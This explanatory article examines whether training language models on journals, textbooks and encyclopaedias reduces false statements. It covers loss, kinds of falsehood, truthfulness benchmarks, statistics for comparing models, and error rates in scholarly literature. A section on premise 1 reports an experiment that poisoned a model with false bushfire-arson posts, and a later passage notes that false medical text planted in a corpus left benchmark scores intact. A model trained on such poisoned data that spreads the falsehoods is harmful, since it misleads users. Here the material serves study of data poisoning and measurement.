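# Does training on authoritative sources make language models more truthful?

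## The case for curated training text, and three ways a model comes to say something false

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns to predict from a corpus, the text its developers train it on. Most of a typical corpus comes from the open web, which includes encyclopaedia articles as well as advertisements, rumours and jokes. These models also produce false statements, which are often fluent and detailed.

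Many people expect a better training corpus to make a model more truthful. They usually propose curation, which means deciding which texts to include, by source, by score or by hand. They usually prefer authoritative sources, such as journals, textbooks, encyclopaedias and official documents. People trust these sources because of who publishes or vets them, but any given claim in them may still be wrong.

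### How a model learns from text

Developers begin by cutting the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this guess with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual token gets a higher probability next time. Over the whole corpus this lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss is

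$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next.

Nothing in that formula refers to the world outside the text. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "cracking your knuckles is", and 70 of them continue with "harmful" and 30 with "harmless". A model that gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 and "harmless" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point (in natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A model whose probabilities matched the medical facts, with 0.01 for "harmful" and 0.99 for "harmless", would have a loss of 3.23, and training would push it toward the first model's probabilities. The objective rewards true text only where the truth is also what people tend to write.

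*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the K2 Team, a university group in Abu Dhabi. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It chose the proportions based on predicted benchmark scores, which led to a web-heavy mix. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data, with the same next-token objective.

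A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard method. The model first imitates good answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Developers can reward an admission of ignorance at this stage, and the K2 Team trained its largest model partly on abstention, or declining to answer. But *K2-Horizon* credits pretraining with most of a model's knowledge, so the pretraining corpus is the obvious place to curate.

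### The argument, premise by premise

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for developing and governing AI that does not lie, warns that next-token prediction trains a system to imitate what people write, including the many false things they write. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which answered that humans typically use 10% of their brain. A larger model would only imitate people better. One remedy the proposal lists is a corpus that gives more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also holds that textbook-style data is likely to improve factual consistency.

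Written out, the argument is short:

1. Models repeat the claims in their training text.
2. Authoritative texts contain fewer false claims than the text they would replace.
3. So models trained on authoritative texts produce fewer falsehoods.

Premise 1 has direct experimental support. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, with 24 charged over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu further trained copies of one model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly with prompts that didn't mention arson. The model asserted arson arrests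 in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

The numbers are small, and the three training runs on the false posts varied widely, giving 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12. Concentrated exposure to false text late in training also differs from a few false pages among trillions of tokens. Still, the comparison with the corrected posts is well controlled, because they covered the same topic in the same amount of text. Removing the falsehood eliminated most of the false answers.

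Models do not automatically repeat what is in their training text, though. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the corpus alone does not determine which claims a model favors. They tested saved copies of open models from many points in pretraining on true claims that sound false (a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) and on common misconceptions. The models' ability to pick what is true over what sounds true rose and fell abruptly between copies, although the training data was one random shuffle throughout.

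Premise 2 is a claim about publishing, and most of the evidence for it comes from outside machine learning: error counts in journals, textbooks and encyclopaedias, and records of retractions, which are journals' formal withdrawals of published papers. It also matters whether false claims cluster in the same documents, because a curator usually accepts or rejects whole documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that about 2% of event mentions in a set of annotated news articles were labelled "certain-false", meaning that the article presents the event as not having happened. Two mentions in the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict, so one such mention raises the probability of another from about 2% to about 4%. The label is a loose proxy for falsehood at best, and a curator who rejected whole articles on this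 signal alone would discard mostly sound text.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if copying accounts for a good part of a model's falsehoods and swapping one corpus for another does no damage elsewhere. Experiments with quality filters (programs that score documents and keep those above a threshold) and with models trained mainly on authoritative text test the conclusion directly. Sorting false statements by how they arise makes it easier to see why the conclusion might fail.

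### Copied falsehoods, hallucinations and outdated claims

A copied falsehood is a false claim that a model repeats from its training text. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, a false belief that many people have written down. *TruthfulQA* calls such answers "imitative falsehoods" and contrasts them with failures of learning, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). Imitating the training text more faithfully would tend to remove errors of this second kind.

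A hallucination is a false claim that a model produces even though the claim appears in none of its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. Many papers call every false output a hallucination, including those copied from training text, so the percentages they report don't apply to curation without adjustment.

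An outdated claim was true or well supported when someone wrote it but no longer is. A common example is a model naming a former office-holder as the current one.

Curation acts directly only on copied falsehoods. Take the arthritis claim out of the corpus and the model has nothing to copy.

Curating training text could increase or reduce hallucinations. When a model invents a birthday, there is no false text behind the error to remove, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model makes errors even when its corpus contains none. A narrower corpus may lead to more hallucinations. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as setting the model's "knowledge boundary", and users will still ask questions that fall outside it. The survey that recommends textbook-style data also warns that gaps in coverage can lead to false assumptions. But models tend to be more accurate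 on facts that appear often in training, so a corpus that states commonly wanted facts more often than the web does might reduce guessing about them.

Curating training text may well increase outdated claims. A textbook takes years to write and review and then stays in use for years more, while a change of minister appears first in the news pages that a strict curator discards. Keeping some newer text does not guarantee current answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases where a model holds both the old fact and the new one and gives the old one by default. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates facts that changed before a model's training cutoff, the date at which its corpus ends, from facts that changed after it. No choice of training text can cover the later changes, which require either retrieval, fetching current documents when someone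 asks the question, or training the model again.

### The most that perfect removal could achieve

As an invented example, suppose a model gives 100 false answers on a test, of which 30 are copied, 50 hallucinated and 20 outdated. If a curator removes every false statement from the corpus without reducing its coverage, at most 30 of the false answers disappear and at least 70 remain. All 30 disappear only if the model now answers correctly or declines to answer in each case. If it guesses instead, and 10 of the 30 guesses are wrong, 80 false answers remain.

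Curation can reduce false statements by at most the copied share, $c$. If it also makes the other two kinds grow by a fraction $g$, the total becomes $(1-c)(1+g)$ of what it was, and the curated model makes fewer false statements only when $g < c/(1-c)$. The other kinds could grow by up to 43% before the gain vanished if $c = 0.3$, but only by about 5% if $c = 0.05$.

| Invented mix of 100 false answers (copied / hallucinated / outdated) | Left if nothing else changes | Left if the other two kinds grow by a fifth |
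|---|---|---|
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 70 | 84 |
| 70 / 20 / 10, questions about popular myths | 30 | 36 |
| 5 / 85 / 10, questions about obscure people | 95 | 114 |
| 10 / 30 / 60, questions about who holds an office | 90 | 108 |

In the last two rows the same perfect curation leaves the model producing more falsehoods than before.

Real mixes vary about as widely. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training text for the sources of false outputs. When models invented software packages in their code, between 38% and 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, did appear in the text searched. When models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names hardly ever occurred in the same document. And when models gave senators the wrong college, the right one was commonly there in the text. (Only one of the models had a published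 corpus; for the others the researchers searched a likely stand-in.)

The 72% package figure overstates what a filter for false text could fix. Some of the names belonged to local files in someone's project, some to functions inside another package, and some to packages since withdrawn from use. The code that contained them was often correct in its original context, so the filter would not remove it.

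Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked models the same question in several forms. A wrong answer that stays the same across every version suggests that the model learned the error, while one that changes suggests a guess. Most errors were persistent on TruthfulQA, a test written around popular misconceptions, but far more were guesses on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. One model scored about 35% on Med-HALT regardless of the order of the answer options, yet reordering them changed its answer to about 60% of the questions. An error that changes with the order of the options probably wasn't copied from the training text, though a persistent error may not have been either. Testing a curated model only on misconceptions therefore measures it where curation can help most.

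### Truthfulness, accuracy and calibration

Truthfulness is the extent to which a model avoids asserting falsehoods. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as a truthful answer, and a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

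A model can easily do well on accuracy or calibration and poorly on truthfulness. In another invented example, model A answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. Model B answers all 100, with 70 right and 30 wrong. B is more accurate, but A is more truthful because it gives fewer false answers. If B attaches 70% confidence to every answer, it is also perfectly calibrated, even though 30 of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so B would score higher than A.

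GPT-3 shows the same separation in practice. *Truthful AI* cites its 44% accuracy on a wide range of standardised tests and a correlation of 0.81 between its accuracy and its confidence. Its confidence therefore tended to rise with its accuracy, though the correlation doesn't show that the two matched. The same model repeated the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting calibration as standard alongside the usual scores. This would help, but a model can express its uncertainty accurately and still assert a myth.

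The distinction matters for curation because most studies of training data report accuracy or loss. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had a language model count the incorrect factual claims in some of the candidate documents so that a selection program could use the count. They evaluated the text selected with the help of these counts by loss, and their main selections by loss and by accuracy on 22 standard tasks. They did not separately measure whether the resulting models asserted fewer falsehoods.

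### Building a curated corpus

The work usually runs in this order. The builder chooses the sources, collects the documents, converts them to plain text and deletes duplicates. The builder then removes known bad items, such as retracted papers, and runs a quality filter over the remaining web text. Next, the builder decides how to handle documents that are outdated or contradict each other, and sets each source's share of the mix, often after training small trial models on several candidate mixes. The builder then runs the full training and checks the finished model.

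## Measuring whether a change in training text made a model more truthful

Measuring the effect of curation requires a second model that differs only in its training text, so the builder has to plan the comparison before training starts. If a model trained on textbooks gives 30 false answers per 100 questions, that result should be compared with the result for the same model trained on ordinary web text, but usually nobody has trained that second model. Outsiders can't use published scores for commercial models instead, because developers change the corpus, model size and fine-tuning between releases, and any of these could explain a difference in scores.

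### A fair comparison

1. Choose the questions, the grading method and the main score, and write them down.
2. Prepare two corpora that differ only in the curation under test.
3. Train one model on each, with the same size, the same number of training tokens and the same settings.
4. Repeat both training runs with several random seeds. A seed fixes the model's starting numbers and the order of its training text.
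5. Fine-tune every model on the same examples in the same way.
6. Put the same questions to every model, in the same words, and hide from the grader which model wrote which answer.

Choosing the questions in advance prevents cherry-picking. If the two corpora make no difference, ten independent tests still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The seeds matter because the same recipe can produce quite different models, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's three runs on the same false posts. Both models need the same fine-tuning because fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions, which changes the number of false answers regardless of the corpus.

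Corpus size is harder to match because curated text is scarce. Suppose a builder has 50 billion tokens of textbooks and journals, and 500 billion tokens of web text. If each model trains once through its corpus, the web model sees ten times as many tokens and may be more truthful for that reason alone. Repeating the curated text ten times evens out the token count, but a model generally learns less from a tenth pass over a page than from a new page, and heavy repetition encourages it to memorise wording. The cleanest option is to draw 50 billion web tokens at random and train each model once through its own 50 billion, but this only answers the question for small training runs. A builder who wants to train each model on 500 billion tokens has to repeat the curated text, and can estimate the effect of repetition by training a third model on ten passes through the random web sample.

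Test questions also leak into training corpora, because people post them online with the answers and papers about benchmarks reprint them. Corpus builders usually search for the exact wording and delete matches, but *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) warns that paraphrased or translated copies easily escape this. It cites a fairly small model that matched GPT-4 on benchmarks leaked this way. The leakage is unlikely to be equal in both corpora. If the web corpus contains the answers and the curated one doesn't, the model trained on web text will look more truthful than it is, which can hide a real gain from curation.

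### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to elicit falsehoods that models copy from their training text. They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model they evaluated answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access, taking about two minutes a question, answered 94% truthfully. Because "No comment" counts as truthful, they also scored informativeness. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

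The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected this, since larger models are better at imitating what people write. But they had picked many of the questions to make a large model fail, so the phrasing might have caused the errors. They tested this by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those. Paraphrasing the original questions also didn't change the scores much, so imitation is the more likely explanation.

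Scores on TruthfulQA have risen a great deal since 2021, when no model did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, call the benchmark saturated, meaning that current models score too high for it to separate them. The small trial models that builders use to compare corpora may instead score too low. If both models in a comparison score at chance, the test can't show which corpus was better.

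A high score on the multiple-choice version may also reflect how the answers are worded. Researchers showed in 2025 that a model could do well by spotting the odd one out among the options, and Lin and colleagues responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that contemporary models approach the human baseline on this version. They also trained a simple classifier on it, using six features of the answers' wording, such as length and the number of negations. The classifier never saw the questions, but it identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They cite an earlier experiment in which a small language model that saw only the answers reached 83%.

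Most of the classifier's success came from counting negations. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly legitimate, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". But it complicates comparisons between corpora. Journal articles contain many hedged and negative statements, so a model trained on them might pick answers in that style and score higher without having learned any more facts. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced these cues, leaving 476 on which the classifier does little better than chance.

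Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6–7% of the original reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the checkers were mistaken in some of those cases.

### Short-answer tests that count abstention

TruthfulQA is a poor measure of hallucinations, which a narrower corpus might increase. To measure them, a builder can ask short factual questions with a single answer and grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known set of such questions, SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, such as which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. Two people answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions whose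 two answers matched. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty.

Grading abstentions separately from wrong answers shows differences between models that accuracy alone does not. On a smaller set of the same kind in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 got 67.9% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 68.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered everything, so it was wrong on the other 32.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 16.7% and declined to answer the rest.

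How to combine the three grades into one score is a matter of choice. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for an incorrect one. A model that thinks it has probability $q$ of being right then gains by answering only if

$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ for each wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 9$ when it is more than 90% sure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies penalties of 1 and 2 to the original SimpleQA results. OpenAI's o1-preview ranks first of eight models with the lower penalty and fifth with the higher. With either penalty, all eight score lower than a model that declined every question would.

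Haas and colleagues cleaned SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. The original had included 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their main score averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6, and Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question and gave about 44 false answers per 100 questions, while Claude Opus 4 gave about 16, so someone studying truthfulness would rank Claude Opus 4 higher.

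*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics and instructs models to answer only if confident. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, not by the total number of questions, so the denominator is smaller for a model that knows more. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives false answers per 100 questions.

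| Model | Correct (%) | Reported "hallucination rate" (%) | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, mid-2026 | 57 | 86 | 37 |
| Lowest rate among strong models, November 2026 | at least 45 | 4.2 | at most 2.3 |

The GPT-5.5 row combines an accuracy figure from Artificial Analysis with a rate quoted in arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), on the assumption that both describe the same setting. The last row comes from Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026), which attributes the result to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The rows aren't strictly comparable because this result is from a newer version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the published questions and those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model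 in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the new version in November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best models have evidently become much more willing to decline to answer, but these scores don't show that better training text was responsible. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. In June 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

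A builder can separate knowledge from caution by asking each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. If the web model's 500 most confident answers contain 50 falsehoods and the curated model's 500 contain 30, the curated model is better at identifying questions it can answer correctly. If the counts are equal and the curated model declines more questions overall, a change in fine-tuning might have produced the same result.

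### Agreement with trusted publishers

Another approach is to measure whether a model's answers agree with trusted sources. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims fact-checked by organisations that pass a yearly review by the International Fact-Checking Network. One example is the claim that scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid. For each claim with a clear verdict, they told the model the date and country and asked whether the claim was true, yes or no.

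About 88% of those claims were false, so a model could score 88% by always answering no. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy on true claims with the accuracy on false ones, so that always answering no scores 50%. The smallest of three versions of Google's PaLM-2 scored 51% and the largest 80%. The middle version scored 72% when they used its written reply and 77% when they compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". A difference that large from the scoring method alone could easily be mistaken for an effect of curating the training text.

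This test suits claims whose truth is hard to settle, but it measures agreement with trusted publishers rather than truth, and Bashlovkina and colleagues say that "even trusted publishers make mistakes". Suppose a publisher is right about 95 of 100 claims. A model that copies all its verdicts would score 100% despite asserting 5 falsehoods, while a model that is right about all 100 claims would score only 95%.

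In a study of curation, this error tends to favor the curated model. Its training text comes from authorities, perhaps including the publishers that supplied the verdicts, so it will tend to repeat their mistakes and be marked correct for them. Short-answer tests have a milder form of the same problem. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and the recall test of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer. Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. If a question like that stays in the test with Wikipedia's date as the answer, a model trained on Wikipedia will be marked correct even if the date is wrong.

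On most questions the authority is right, so it hardly matters whether a model has learned the truth or only the authority's position. To tell which it has learned, a developer needs questions on which the authority is known to be wrong, such as questions based on retracted papers.

### School-style exams and loss

Studies of training data more often report scores on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, which ranges from school to professional level, or ARC, which covers school science. These exams measure knowledge, and more knowledge reduces how often a model has to guess. But they give no credit for declining to answer, and few of their questions involve common misconceptions.

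*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested whether models would notice when the correct option was removed from exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the most cautious of eleven models still gave an answer 31% of the time. Qwen models did so at least 90% of the time on every exam tested. The study also removed the passages from a reading-comprehension exam. One model still got 67% right, compared with its ordinary score of 96%, so part of that score doesn't depend on reading the passages.

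Textbooks also share vocabulary with exams and often end a chapter with practice questions, so a corpus full of them could raise a model's MMLU score partly by making the format familiar. Scores can also fail to drop when a model becomes less truthful. Researchers have put false medical text into a corpus without lowering the resulting model's scores on standard medical benchmarks.

Loss measures truthfulness even less directly. Each model has an advantage on text that resembles its own corpus, so the choice of test text can decide which model has the lower loss. Very few tokens in a document determine whether a claim is true. In the knuckle-cracking example, the two models' losses differed by 2.62 at the word "harmful" or "harmless", which is less than 0.003 when averaged over an article of 1,000 tokens. As Lin and colleagues argue, lowering the loss on web text should also make copied falsehoods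 more common.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Any set of questions is a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong. For a model that gets about half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions right, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{817}} \approx 0.0175,$$

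or 1.75 percentage points. When two models' scores are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, so the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is nearly 5 points. A model trained on curated text could score 4 points higher and the result would still be compatible with no improvement at all.

Independent scores waste information, however, because both models can answer the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both and reveal nothing about the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the curated model gets right and $c$ the number that only the web model gets right. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

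$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose the web model gets 400 questions right and the curated model 433, with $b = 73$ and $c = 40$. The gap is 4.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval from −0.8 to 8.9 points, which includes zero. Pairing the same answers by question reduces the standard error to 1.3 points and gives an interval from 1.5 to 6.6 points.

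The gain from pairing depends on how often the models differ:

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Uncertainty of the gap with 817 questions | Questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent scores) | ±4.8 points | about 9,800 |
| 30% | ±3.8 points | about 5,900 |
| 20% | ±3.1 points | about 3,900 |
| 10% | ±2.2 points | about 2,000 |

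Even in the best of these cases, TruthfulQA is too small to detect a 2-point gain reliably, and its cleaned version has only 476 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites earlier work showing that many standard language tests are also too small to detect the effects that papers claim.

A model may answer the same question differently on another try. Asking each question several times reduces this part of the uncertainty in its score. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score.

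The formulas above also assume that the questions are unrelated. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the real uncertainty is larger. Miller found it to be three times larger on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. This problem especially affects experiments on corpora, because one added source can change a whole group of answers. For example, a gazetteer of Colombia in the curated corpus might have supplied most of those 119 founding dates. That one book could then raise the SimpleQA score by up to 2.8 points, which could be mistaken for a broader improvement. Treating questions that share a source as a single group avoids this mistake.

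Pairing does not reduce the variation between training runs. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds (an invented figure), comparing one run on each corpus would add a standard error of 2.1 points to the gap, however many questions the test contained. Three runs on each corpus would reduce that to 1.2. Each extra run costs as much as the first, so builders who want several seeds usually have to make the comparison with small models.

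## Choosing the sources: how often journals, textbooks and encyclopaedias are wrong

The case for curation depends on authoritative texts containing fewer false claims than the text they replace. Researchers have checked several kinds of authoritative text for errors, but they counted different things, and some of the figures don't measure falsehood directly. For example, a finding that another team can't repeat may still be true, and a textbook with an error may be right in every other sentence.

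### Journal findings that other teams tried to repeat

The most direct check on a journal finding is replication, which means asking the same question again with new data. SCORE, a large research programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, did this for the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance.

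A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

The replication success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The most generous definition pools the new data with the old, so the original data help determine whether the result counts as replicated. Some of the strictest count a replication as a failure if its effect is either much smaller or much larger than the original.

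Earlier projects had similar results. In the best known, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) tried to replicate 100 psychology studies and succeeded with fewer than 40%. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports replication rates of 61% for 18 economics studies and 62% for 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

Results were worse for laboratory biology in Brazil, where 56 laboratories repeated experiments that Brazilian researchers had published between 1998 and 2017. The experiments used three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The laboratories produced at least one valid replication for 45 experiments. The combined new results were significant in the original direction for only 9 of these (20%), though at least half of the teams involved judged the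 replication a success in 42% of cases.

Some of these failures probably reflect problems with the replications. A committee rejected 53 of the 143 replications the laboratories completed, often because a team had departed from its plan. Measurements also varied more than the planners had expected, so many of the remaining replications were too small to detect the original effect reliably.

### Why a failed replication does not prove a claim false

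A repeat of a study can miss a real effect by chance or because the people running it make mistakes. It may also differ from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed participants material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the choice might change the result without making the original finding false.

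Exaggerated effects are another reason. Journals mostly publish statistically significant results, and a small study is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated its effect. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. If the real effect was half that size, the chance of detecting it was about 63%.

This makes a large difference to what a replication rate implies. Let $t$ be the share of claims that are true and $w$ the chance that a replication detects a true effect. A claim with no effect behind it still has a 2.5% chance of "replicating" by luck, so the expected replication rate is

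$$R = t\,w + 0.025\,(1-t), \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = \frac{R - 0.025}{w - 0.025}.$$

If $R = 0.493$ and real effects are as large as the published ones, about 48% of the claims are true, rising to about 77% if real effects are half as large. The calculation is rough because it gives every replication the median chance of success. It also counts a claim as true if the effect exists at any size, which is fair for "tutoring raises test scores" but not for "tutoring raises test scores by 20%".

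Chance alone doesn't explain the 10% of papers with opposite results, because where no effect exists, it should produce a significant opposite result only about 2.5% of the time. Some of these effects may change direction between settings, in which case the original claim was too general.

A successful replication doesn't prove a claim true either, since both studies may share the same flaw. Researchers can look for some flaws by reanalysing the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. Their analyses reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no effect or no clear result 24% of the time, and the opposite conclusion 2% of the time. So overconfidence seems to be a more common problem in these papers than getting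 the direction of an effect wrong.

These projects cover only a small part of what journals publish. SCORE included only quantitative studies with positive results and left out physics, chemistry and mathematics. Even prominent medical findings often go untested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of 89 eligible studies.

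### Misquoted sources, wrong statistics and invented data

Articles also misreport other articles. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with the sources cited for them. They estimate that 16.9% of such statements are wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source. One article stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

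At the 8.0% rate, an article with 40 such statements would contain about three serious misrepresentations. A model can't reliably detect them during pretraining, because the cited source rarely appears next to the statement.

The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated 25.4%, but the newer analysis gives a lower figure because its calculation allows for authors often citing the same reference several times. Applying the new method to the older studies gives 17.0%.

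A statement with a bad citation can still be true, though. The sentence about Korsakoff's syndrome may just have the wrong reference. The 16.9% also includes cases where an author cites a review instead of the original study, and those statements may be accurate. Rates varied so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to have a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%.

Statistical errors are easier to count because software can recalculate the results. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) analysed the output of a program that rechecked significance tests in 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences. In 12.6% of the articles, at least one error changed whether a result counted as significant. These errors affected only about 1.5% of the individual tests, and some may be false alarms, because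 the program misread one common type of test. The articles wrongly reported 8,515 results as significant and only 1,589 as not significant.

Recalculation doesn't catch invented data if the sums are correct. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient records behind 153 clinical trials and found false data in 44%. These were submitted manuscripts, so the figure doesn't apply to published trials. The paper also cites a manual check of more than 20,000 published biomedical papers, which found improperly duplicated images in about 4%. Journals retract some papers like these, usually years later.

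### Citations and prestige as signs of reliability

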